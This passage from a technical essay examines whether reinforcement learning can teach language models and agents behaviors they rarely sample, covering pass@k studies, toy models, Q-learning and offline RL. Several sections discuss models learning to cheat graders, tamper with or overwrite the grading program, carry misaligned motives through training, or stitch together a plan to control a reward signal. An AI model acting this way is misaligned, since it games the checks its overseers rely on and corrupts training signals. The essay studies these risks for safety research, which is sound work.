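They then average over problems and compare the trained model with the base model (the same model before reinforcement learning). The base model should catch up as $k$ grows if training only makes existing successes more frequent, but a gap should remain if training adds abilities.

Pass@$k$ has two weaknesses. First, in mathematics, a model sometimes reaches the right number through a wrong argument, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Second, with an extremely large $k$, even random typing would solve every problem, so any claim about what a model can do depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

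### Evidence that training mostly makes old successes more frequent

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base and trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$.

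To observe this during training, they ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 2,000 competition problems, and kept another 821 for testing. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
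| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became four times as likely to solve a training problem on the first attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell slightly. Five other policy gradient algorithms, including PPO, gave similar results.

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved few problems that their base models had not. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, where lucky guesses are nearly impossible, the trained model solved one problem that the base model had missed but failed on four that the base model had solved. They also read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

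Their explanation is close to the sampled-behavior argument. The space of possible texts is so large that a model can find rewarded answers only with guidance from pretraining. Most answers that depart from that guidance are nonsense and receive no reward, so the updates push the model back toward what it already tended to write.

Other studies have found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 samples. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, and found that much of the gain came from finishing an answer before the token limit. Most of the rest came from getting familiar kinds of problems right more often.

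Even 256 samples can miss an ability that a model has but rarely shows. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew up to 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 in some puzzles. They compared the models question by question, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

*The Invisible Leash?* used ProRL as one of its main test cases. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for unusually long, with several changes to GRPO meant to keep the model exploring. Its creators had argued that such training makes new problems solvable, and four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that its base model had solved. Luck in sampling would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is probably real. Total losses also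 exceeded total gains for all seven other trained models in the paper.

First-attempt success rates on the puzzles can be misleading. On hard graph-coloring problems, ProRL's first-attempt success rate was 96 percent and the base model's was 12 percent, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL's first-attempt rate was 28 percent and the base model's was 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 percent of the puzzles and ProRL solved 30 percent.

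### How training loses correct answers

The training objective does not require these losses. Wu and colleagues show that an idealized update, applied to each question separately, would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and none would become rarer. The losses must therefore come from how real training approximates that update, using few samples and weights shared across questions.

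Li and colleagues isolated the effect of drawing few samples per update in a toy model with 300 possible answers. Two groups of answers are correct and earn the same reward. In the symmetric version, each group starts with about 48 percent of the probability. The policy draws 8, 16 or 32 answers per update, and whichever group happens to come up more often gains probability. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare within 1,000 updates that a batch would contain fewer than one of its answers on average. Only 2.6 percent of those groups recovered over the next 200 updates.

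Training on a finite sample can nearly eliminate a behavior that was common at first and earned full reward, so the sampled-behavior argument applies to good behavior too. When two behaviors earn equal reward, which one survives can depend on luck, regardless of which the designers would prefer.

Shared weights cause losses of another kind. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured how training on one problem $x$ changes the probability of an answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the change is approximately

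$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

where $y$ is the sampled answer and $A$ its advantage. The dot product is large when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training continued, each update had more influence on other problems, and the correct solutions that the base model had written became less likely. Averaged over four test sets, pass@256 fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps. Most of the rewarded samples came from problems that the model could already solve, and learning from them made rare solutions to other problems even less likely. When they trained only on problems with low success rates and added a penalty for forgetting, pass@k rose instead. The decline is therefore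 avoidable in policy-gradient training.

Training on one kind of task can also have this effect on another. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) call the successful trajectories that a model is likely to produce within a fixed number of samples its "effective rewardable support". After they trained a model on mathematics, its average success rate at following instructions about length and format rose by 6.5 points, but the share of these prompts with at least one success in 32 samples fell by 9.8 points. Later training on instructions would then have successes to learn from on fewer prompts.

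Training on instructions instead made the model start its mathematical answers differently, often giving an answer before any reasoning. In two base models, the first tokens that became most likely after this training had average probabilities of only 1.9 and 0.4 percent before it. These results come from one training run per setting, but they show that training can turn a rare choice into the usual one if it is common enough to appear in the samples.

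Chen and colleagues try to remove the same limit. If every correct answer to a problem is too rare to sample, training has no successes to reinforce. They therefore have a second model review the answer in chunks, cut it off at the first wrong step, and write a correction of at most 64 tokens before letting the first model continue.

If each correct next token has a probability of at least $\nu$, then correcting $N$ tokens can bring in answers that are up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times rarer. With $\nu=0.01$ and three corrected tokens, that factor is a million. On mathematics and code, the method beat the strongest alternative by up to 9.44 percentage points. Part of each corrected answer comes from outside the policy, so the policy is no longer the only source of candidate behaviors. Li and colleagues do something similar by storing correct answers from the base model and training on them again when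 they become too rare.

### Evidence of new abilities

The most informative evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled all of the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a made-up grammar. The training text contained only single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used GRPO to train the model to reduce long strings to a single symbol, with a reward that depended only on the format and the final symbol.

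Each answer was limited to 256 tokens so that the harder problems would be too long to solve one step at a time. The model needed shortcuts that did two or more steps at once, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". At the two hardest levels, which training did not include, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After training, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

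The researchers knew the grammar, so they could check every step and see how this happened. GRPO first made the model better at ordinary single steps. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations, and by 12,500 they had overtaken single steps. The model found shortcuts on problems where they helped, then reused and combined them. An imitation method that copied only successful answers did worse on the hard problems, because it also copied the invalid steps that some of those answers contained.

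The result depended on the pretraining text. The shortcuts did not take hold when the text contained the same proportion of simplifying steps but fewer in a row. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning combines weak components from the base model into procedures.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. There were four levels of difficulty with 40 problems each, and the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a simplification rule that no demonstration had contained and no training problem had required, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

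The evidence from more practical tasks varies in quality. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications of programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3 percent of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7 percent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts, so the starting model may be able to solve some of the 33, but only rarely.

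*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning does expand what agents with a search tool can do. On 100 questions that require one search to build on another, the trained model solved five that the base model had missed in 64 attempts, and lost one that the base model had solved. This evidence is thin, because a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts. On mathematics, which was not in the training, the trained model gained three problems and lost three. *KARL* (2026) found that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model in sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the base model could not solve a problem or only rarely solved it.

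The results also depend on the starting model and the training objective. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that had not finished pretraining, and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the objective and raised pass@k above the base model's level in most settings, even at large $k$.

These findings are fairly consistent with each other. In subjects that pretraining has covered thoroughly, such as competition mathematics, reinforcement learning finds few new solutions and mainly makes good answers more frequent. Longer training can teach a model to combine the parts of a solution when pretraining has supplied those parts but seldom the whole. Even in the ProRL comparison, 39 of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics.

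### From "never tried" to "too rare to sample"

A language model gives some probability to every text that its settings allow it to write. Wu and colleagues make this point about correct solutions, but it also applies to a plan to tamper with the grading program. If a model's settings allow an extreme strategy, saying that the model would never try it can only mean that the strategy is too rare to turn up within the sampling budget. Even 8,192 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 2,700.

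Training also samples more answers than the pass@k studies suggest. In the small academic training run by Yue and colleagues, each step used 128 problems with eight answers each. Over 450 steps, that is about 460,000 answers, or 230 for each of the 2,000 training problems. A solution that works on only one problem therefore has about 230 chances to appear, close to the 256 attempts in their test. A strategy that works on every problem, such as altering the grading program, could appear in any of the 460,000 answers. If its probability stayed at one in 100,000 per answer, it would appear between four and five times on average, with a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once.

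Sampling a behavior once is not enough to make it common, but it matters more on hard problems. If seven of eight answers fail honestly and one succeeds by cheating, GRPO reinforces the cheating answer as strongly as it reinforced the robot's single press. But the robot could always get a decent reward by tidying, whereas a model can't get any reward honestly on a problem it can't solve.

Training on a wide range of tasks can also make a strategy more likely before the model has ever carried it out in full. For example, a ten-step strategy will almost never occur if each step has only a one-in-twenty chance. But other tasks may reward the steps separately, as when a model learns to read configuration files, work around permission errors and edit test scripts. If each step's probability rises to 90 percent in the relevant situation, all ten occur together in about 35 percent of attempts. The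 shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed developed from practiced steps in much the same way. The sampled-behavior argument is therefore weaker for a strategy made of ordinary, useful steps than for one made of strange ones.

### What the starting model brings

Turner's original case for the argument assumed a system that starts with few ideas about reward. In 2022 he asked why a robot that puts trash away should start to think about reward, any more than a robot in a blue room should start to think about making the wall blue. In 2025 he added that he had not realized that pretraining would let a language model have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning. He wrote that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts", but that the question still has to be settled by evidence.

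A language model has read about rewards, graders, cheating students and programs that exploited a bug in their scoring, so thoughts about how to please the grader can appear in its samples from the start of training. The sampled-behavior argument offers no protection against thoughts the model already samples, which is a substantial limitation. Whether training makes these thoughts dominant is a separate question.

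Geodesic, a research group that studies what models are like before heavy reinforcement learning, built toy models in 2026 to show how much the starting policy can matter. In the simplest one, two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less. The first two have the same advantage, so whichever starts out more likely gets larger updates, and the gap between their probabilities widens.

In a second version, the model can fail, do the task honestly, or cheat. Honest work succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks, for an average reward of 0.8, and cheating always earns the reward of 1. Early in training, the model nearly always fails, so its overall average reward is close to zero. The push on honest work is then about $0.8\,\pi_{\text{honest}}$ and the push on cheating about $1\,\pi_{\text{cheat}}$. Honest work's lead over cheating therefore grows if it starts more than 1.25 times as likely.

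That lead does not last in this model. Once honest work is dominant, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest work has almost no advantage left, while cheating still has an advantage of 0.2. With exact gradients and enough training, cheating always becomes dominant. With sampled updates, the outcome varies from run to run, and even a starting policy that looks safe under exact gradients can sample a few cheating answers early and learn to cheat. A good start delays cheating, which may be enough if developers stop training soon enough.

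In a third version, the model has motives as well as actions. An aligned motive and a misaligned one produce the same behavior during training but different behavior elsewhere. Both receive the same reward, so their starting proportions determine which one grows, and the training scores are identical either way. Sampling doesn't prevent the misaligned motive from being reinforced, because the ordinary work that gets rewarded is sampled often.

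Geodesic states that these toy models do not prove anything about language models. They have three actions or motives, one task, and in the first two cases a separate logit for each action. They are useful because they show that the sampled-behavior argument cannot be used to predict what a trained system will do without knowing what it was likely to do at the start of training.

### Whether the mathematics results carry over

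The results on mathematical ability support the mechanism behind the argument. When correct answers are too rare to sample, ordinary policy gradient training often fails to find them, and it tends to make other rare answers rarer. These results don't directly measure how likely a model is to learn an extreme strategy, because a hard proof and an act of sabotage are rare for different reasons.

A model seldom writes a correct proof because it has to get many difficult steps right. It may know how to tamper with a grader but seldom do so because it is not inclined to. A small change in the prompt or in the first few words of the model's response could make such behavior much more likely, as the shift in opening tokens that Wei and colleagues observed suggests. A tampering strategy can also earn reward on thousands of different tasks, whereas a proof helps with one. Pass@k counts problems solved,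 so the score would not change if a model adopted an entirely new way of solving problems it could already solve.

A direct test would put a model in a sealed environment where one extreme action, such as overwriting the grading program, is possible and earns full reward. Researchers would first estimate how likely the model is to take that action. If it is very rare, they could add up the probabilities the model gives to many written examples of it, which gives a lower bound on its probability without having to sample it. They would then prepare versions of the model in which the action's starting probability is one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion, and train each version on the same number of answers.

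If the sampled-behavior argument is right, overwriting the grader will spread only in versions where it appears in the samples. A matching set of runs in which overwriting earns no reward would show whether its probability also rises through learning on other tasks. The runs would also have to vary in training length and variety of tasks, since either could cause overwriting to start appearing in the samples.

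Geodesic has proposed related experiments on how the starting policy shapes the result of reinforcement learning. In one, researchers would give a model a harmless habit that doesn't affect reward, such as calling software bugs goblins, vary how often the habit occurs at the start, and measure how much of it survives training. In another, they would look for the habit on tasks outside the training. Neither experiment can show how rare a highly rewarded action must be before training misses it, because the habit earns no extra reward.

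## Q-learning and the maximum over untried actions

With policy gradients, an action has to be sampled before its reward can affect training. When a system trained with Q-learning takes an action, the update uses the highest estimated value among all the actions available in the next situation, including actions the system may never have taken.

### The update

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each situation. When the system takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$, it changes the estimate as follows:

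$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The target itself contains an estimate, and updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. The reward $r$ comes from an action the system took, but the maximum covers every action it could take next, including any it has never tried.

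SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, is named after what its update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its target is $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the system actually takes next.

Suppose the robot already has correct values for both actions at the desk, 10 for pressing the button and 0 for going back, but still presses on only one visit in 100,000. Let the discount $\gamma$ be 0.9. Q-learning then gives walking to the desk a target of 9 on every visit. SARSA gives it a target of 0 on almost every visit, and the average is 0.00009. Both methods learn values, so the difference comes from SARSA being on-policy and Q-learning being off-policy.

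SARSA offers only limited protection against an overestimate of the value of pressing. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, and the overestimate makes that action pressing, it will press. But SARSA uses the estimate for pressing only when the robot is about to press, so the robot receives the real reward one step later. In Q-learning, the estimate can keep raising the value of the walk even if the robot turns back each time without pressing.

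### Where the estimate for an untried action comes from

Suppose the robot has never pressed the button, but its network outputs 8 for pressing it because pressing buttons in other rooms has led to high rewards. Walking to the desk then has a target of $0.9\times 8=7.2$, while tidying is worth 1. After a few trips to the desk, each ending with the robot going back, the network ranks walking above tidying, so training has reinforced walking because of a reward the robot has never received.

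With a table that starts at zero, the same trips give walking a target of 0, and the robot keeps tidying. If every entry starts at 5 instead, the robot presses the button by the fourth episode at the latest, assuming a learning rate of 1 and a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimate for tidying drops to 1 once the robot tries it, and the estimate for idling drops to 0. The estimate for walking drops only to 4.5, because the desk still has untried actions with estimates of 5. When the robot tries those actions, the estimate for going back drops to 0 and the estimate for pressing the button rises to 10.

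*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves a general version of this. When Q-learning with a table trains on a fixed set of data, it converges to the optimal values for a slightly altered environment, in which any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives the table's starting value as its reward. If the robot's data lack only the press, the robot ends up preferring the walk when the starting value for pressing is above 1.11, regardless of the button's true reward.

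Taking the maximum over actions gives Q-learning no information about the actions it hasn't tried. Value iteration sent the robot to the button because it had a correct list of rewards. For an untried action, Q-learning has only its starting value and, if it uses a network, whatever the network has generalized from other actions.

Generalization can produce wrong values even when the data contain only the correct action in each situation. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two situations and two actions, using an older method that values an action by averaging over similar situations in which the data contain it. The first action earns 1 in the first situation, and every other choice earns 0. Because each action appears once in the data, the method gives it the same value in both situations. With a discount of 0.9, the first action is valued at about 5.3 and the second at about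 4.7. The learner therefore takes the first action in both situations, although the data contain no example of it in the second, where it earns nothing.

### Why the errors tend to be too high

Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, calculate the size of this bias in a simple case. If $m$ actions are equally good, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of

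$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

Suppose the desk has four untried buttons, none of them connected to anything, and the errors in their estimated values range from −2 to 2. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the four averages 1.2. After discounting, the walk's target averages at least 1.08, slightly more than tidying is worth, so the useless desk looks better than the task.

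A more flexible network doesn't necessarily reduce the overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the values of ten equally good actions, giving each curve the true value at a number of points. More flexible curves passed through all their points but were less accurate between them, so the maximum over the ten actions was even more inflated.

They then looked for the bias in DQN (deep Q-network), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and plays Atari video games from pixels. DQN overestimated its future score in all 49 games they tested, by varying amounts. In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the actual scores fell as the estimates became extremely high.

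To reduce overestimation, Double DQN uses the current network to pick the next action with the highest estimated value, and an older copy of the network to estimate that action's value. If one copy overestimates an action, the other may give it a lower value. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7. However, the two copies aren't independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

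Bootstrapping also passes the errors backward. If every maximum is 0.1 too high and the discount is 0.99, the excess can build up to almost 10 in a long task, about the same as the reward from the robot's button. The bias favors actions with unreliable estimates, not extreme strategies in particular. Untried actions usually have the least reliable estimates.

### Learning from another agent's data

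Fujimoto and colleagues use the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic values at actions that the data do not cover. To test how much this error harms performance, they trained agents to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot using only data that another agent had collected. The trained agents and the data-collecting agent all used DDPG, a method for continuous actions in which a second network learns to output the action to which the Q-network gives the highest value.

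The first of three experiments used data from an agent's entire training run of a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its movements so that the data would cover many different actions. In the second, two agents learned at the same time from identical data, but only one acted in the environment. The third used a million steps from an expert agent.

In all three, the agent that could not act did much worse than the agent that collected the data. With expert data, it quickly began to favor movements the expert had never made. Its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn to hop.

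The second experiment is the most informative, because the two agents had the same algorithm and the same data, but the passive agent did worse in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the agents' initial policies. The active agent's data showed what happened when it followed its own estimates. The passive agent had no such feedback, so it could overrate a movement indefinitely.

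The problem depends on how much the data covers. On two much simpler tasks, 5,000 steps of random movement covered enough of the possibilities for DDPG to learn successfully. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods also performed poorly with fixed data on Atari games, doing worse than both ordinary DQN and the policy that had collected the data.

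These experiments contradict a general version of the sampled-behavior argument, since training repeatedly made agents favor actions absent from their data. But the experiments are weak evidence that Q-learning would find a lucrative extreme strategy, because the agents favored those actions due to mistaken estimates and earned less reward as a result.

### When the system can test its estimates

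An agent that learns online, collecting new data as it acts, will eventually try an action that it overrates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overrating can even be useful, because it leads the agent to places it knows little about, and the new data correct the estimate.

If the button is disconnected, the robot walks over, presses it, receives nothing, and lowers its estimate from 8 toward 0. After some wasted trips, it goes back to tidying. If the button works, the robot receives 10 and raises its estimate. Testing corrects estimates that are too high, but it doesn't eliminate an extreme action whose reward really is high. The correction also comes too late if the first attempt is itself dangerous.

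Underestimates can protect the designers. If the network outputs −3 for pressing, the robot has no reason to press, and without exploration the mistake can last forever. But designers usually make Q-learning systems explore. In the DQN setup that van Hasselt and colleagues used, the agent starts by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls to 10 percent over the first million steps. A fully random robot would press the button in one episode out of six, so the premise that it doesn't try the behavior early in training would be false from the start.

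After the first press, Q-learning can also change behavior faster than a policy gradient. Suppose the table starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and one action in ten is random. The first press happens after about 600 episodes and raises the estimate for pressing from 0 to 1. That is already higher than the estimate for going back, so the robot now presses on nearly every visit. After about five more visits, which take some 150 episodes, the estimate for walking to the desk exceeds the estimate for tidying. Under the policy gradient, the robot still turned back on nearly every visit after its first press, and each of those visits made the walk less likely.

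DQN also stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly, which is called experience replay. With van Hasselt and colleagues' settings, the memory holds a million steps, and training uses each one about eight times on average. When the estimate for pressing goes up, every stored walk to the desk gets a higher target the next time DQN trains on it, even if the robot then turned back and earned nothing.

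Still, the maximum can't pass back a reward that the system has neither found nor predicted. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game that requires a long series of correct moves before the player scores any points. Both DQN and Double DQN scored zero, while the human tester averaged more than 4,000 points. The argument's point about elaborate schemes therefore applies to Q-learning to some extent, provided that the intermediate steps earn no reward and generalization doesn't give them high estimated values.

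### Keeping untried actions out

Researchers have developed several ways to keep untried actions from influencing Q-learning on fixed data. The simplest is to take the maximum only over actions that the data contain in each situation. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this finds the best policy that uses only actions from the data, provided the Q-values are stored in a table and the environment is deterministic. For large problems, they train a network to generate actions similar to those in the data, then pick the one to which the Q-network assigns the highest value. In all three hopping experiments, this version matched or beat the agent that collected the data.

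Conservative Q-learning keeps the maximum but lowers the estimates that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error. In its main form, for a situation $s$ in which the data contain action $a_{\text{data}}$, the penalty is

$$c\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\right]$$

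where $c$ sets its strength. The first term is close to the highest estimate in the situation, so training pushes down whichever action looks best. The second term pushes the action in the data back up.

If the network outputs 8 for pressing and 0 for going back, almost all of the penalty's downward push falls on pressing. The data contain no press, so nothing pushes that estimate back up, and it falls below the estimate for going back. The target for walking to the desk then drops to about zero. The same would happen if the reward for pressing the button were ten million. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a strong enough penalty, the learned values exaggerate how much better the actions in the data are, on average, than the actions the penalty pushes down.

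They compared their method with SAC, a standard off-policy method with no such protection, and with plain imitation of the data. They tested each method on three simulated walking robots and scored it on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100.

| Robot and source of data | Imitation | SAC | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random policy | 2.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
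| Half-cheetah, expert | 107.0 | −1.9 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, random policy | 9.8 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.0 | 0.7 | 109.9 |
| Walker, random policy | 1.6 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Walker, expert | 125.7 | −0.3 | 153.9 |

SAC did worse with the expert's data than with random data on all three robots. Random movements are poor examples to follow, but they cover many more actions than the expert's data do, which leaves fewer untried actions whose values SAC can misjudge. With the penalty, the expert's data became useful again.

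Implicit Q-learning goes further and never looks up the value of an action outside the data during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, start from SARSA's target, which uses only actions in the data, and make it more optimistic. They train a separate estimate $V(s)$ of each situation's value by minimizing

$$\left|\tau-\mathbf{1}[u<0]\right|u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

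over the actions in the data. The indicator is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, $V(s)$ is the ordinary average, as in SARSA. With a larger $\tau$, good actions count for more, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best action in the data. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is then $r+\gamma V(s')$.

$\tau$ affects how common a rewarding action must be in the data before it changes the robot's preferences. Suppose the value of pressing, once it appears in the data, is correctly estimated as 10. With $\tau=0.5$, the robot prefers walking to the desk over tidying only if the data contain a press on at least one desk visit in nine. With $\tau=0.9$, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for their maze tasks, one visit in 73 is enough. With the full maximum over the actions in the data, a single press is enough.

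Implicit Q-learning turns the values into a policy by imitating the actions in the data, giving more weight to those with higher advantages. The policy's objective sums log-probabilities of those actions, much as REINFORCE's does, and has no term for actions absent from the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning from fixed data can improve a policy without maximizing over unsupported actions. So a value method can have much of the property that Turner described for policy gradients, even though it is off-policy.

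### New strategies from familiar actions

Even when these repairs exclude untried actions, Q-learning can still learn a strategy that no episode in the data followed. Suppose that in some episodes the robot walks to the desk and goes back, and in others it starts at the desk and presses the button, but no episode contains both the walk and the press. Q-learning can still combine them, because the press raises the value of being at the desk and the walk leads there. Restricting the maximum to actions in the data doesn't prevent this, since the data contain both actions. Conservative and implicit Q-learning can also combine them. REINFORCE would give the walk no credit for the button until the robot walked over and pressed it in the same episode.

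Researchers value this ability, which they call stitching. Kostrikov and colleagues tested it on simulated four-legged robots in three mazes, with two datasets for each maze. The data for the larger mazes contained few or no efficient routes to the goal. One method estimated the value of the data-collecting policy and then improved on that policy only once. It scored zero on both datasets for the largest maze, where implicit Q-learning scored 39.6 and 47.5 out of 100. Across all six datasets, implicit Q-learning's scores totaled 378, compared with 304 for conservative Q-learning and 125 for the method that improved only once.

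Q-learning can learn an extreme strategy, such as a plan to take control of a reward signal, without ever having carried out the whole plan. The steps may each appear somewhere in the data. If one episode shows that the last step is rewarded, stitching can carry its value back through steps from other episodes, as long as each step leads to a situation where the next was taken. The absence of the complete strategy from the data therefore doesn't show that Q-learning won't learn it.

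### How strict the limits should be

Recent work adjusts how strictly a learner is limited to its data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) places three common approaches on one scale. A method can imitate the better actions in the data, stay close to how often each action occurs there, or choose freely among the actions that occur at all. The last approach, called a support constraint, gives an action zero probability if the policy that collected the data would never take it, but lets a rare action in the data become common. The paper's method adjusts its position on the scale during training.

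*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) applies a support constraint to systems that must adapt to a new task without further training. When its method estimates how well a policy would do, it gives zero weight to situations and actions outside the data.

A strict constraint also excludes useful discoveries, which gives developers a reason to relax it. In *GSBR*, Xu, Berg and colleagues (2026) use online reinforcement learning to improve robot policies trained by imitation. Their method lets the robot choose freely among actions close to those the original policy proposes. It penalizes actions outside that region more the farther away they are, so the robot can still choose an unfamiliar action if its estimated value is high enough. Across 19 tasks, the average success rate rose from 33 to 95 percent, the highest of any method they compared.

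That is a large practical gain, but it weakens the safety property. A finite penalty can stop a robot from acting on small errors in its estimates but still allow an action with an enormous estimated reward. Xu and colleagues also note that many modern generative policies in theory give every action some probability. As with language models, it is then more useful to ask which actions appear in a limited number of samples.

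Xu and colleagues show that learned Q-values can help improve large pretrained robot models, although their method leaves the large model unchanged and trains a smaller policy alongside it. Researchers don't yet know whether Q-learning can work equally well as the main training method for language models on long tasks. One reason for doubt is that errors from bootstrapping have more steps to build up over in a longer task. But Q-learning can also reuse old data and combine partial successes, which would be especially valuable when each attempt takes hours. If developers adopt Q-learning for such tasks, they can't assume that the reassurance about policy gradients also applies to Q-learning.

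### Whether reward is the target of Q-learning

One reader of Turner's essay asked whether the argument's restriction to policy gradients means that reward is the optimization target in Q-learning. The question is natural because a Q-learning system estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A policy network trained with REINFORCE only has to output action probabilities and need not predict reward.

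Turner had touched on the difference in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. Paul Christiano wrote that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward, usually by estimating the gradient of the reward. Turner replied that this "describes vanilla PG [policy gradient] but not DQN". DQN's updates reduce the gap between the network's current estimates and their targets instead of following an estimate of the reward gradient, and the behavior changes because the system acts on the new estimates.

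A Q-learning system chooses the action with the highest estimated future reward, which may differ from the reward it would actually get. If the robot's network has learned from thousands of tidy rooms and outputs 0 for an unfamiliar button, the robot will tidy, even though pressing the button would yield ten times as much reward. If the network correctly outputs 10, the robot will press the button, even if that leaves the room untidy. The same algorithm can therefore produce a robot that ignores the button or one that seeks it out, depending on what the network has learned about buttons.

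## Policy updates from critics, preference pairs and teacher models

REINFORCE and PPO, the examples Turner named, assign credit only to actions the system took. But other methods that train a policy directly, including some that researchers call policy gradients, also evaluate actions it did not take.

### Summing over every action

In the score-function estimate, the one action taken on a visit stands in for everything the policy might have done there. If a critic can estimate the Q-value of every action, no stand-in is necessary. Ciosek and Whiteson (2018), in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sampled term for each situation with a sum over all actions,

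$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate. The robot still has to act, both to reach new situations and to train the critic, but the action it takes need not appear in the policy update at all.

Suppose the critic outputs 8 for pressing the button and 0 for going back, although the robot has never pressed the button. The push on the logit for pressing is the action's probability times its estimated advantage, or about 0.00008, on every visit to the desk. REINFORCE gives essentially no push on 99,999 visits out of 100,000 and a push of about 10 on the remaining one. Summing over actions means the push no longer depends on which action is sampled, but it now depends on an estimate that has not been checked against any reward from pressing. If the critic output −3, each visit would make pressing slightly less likely, regardless of the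 button's actual reward.

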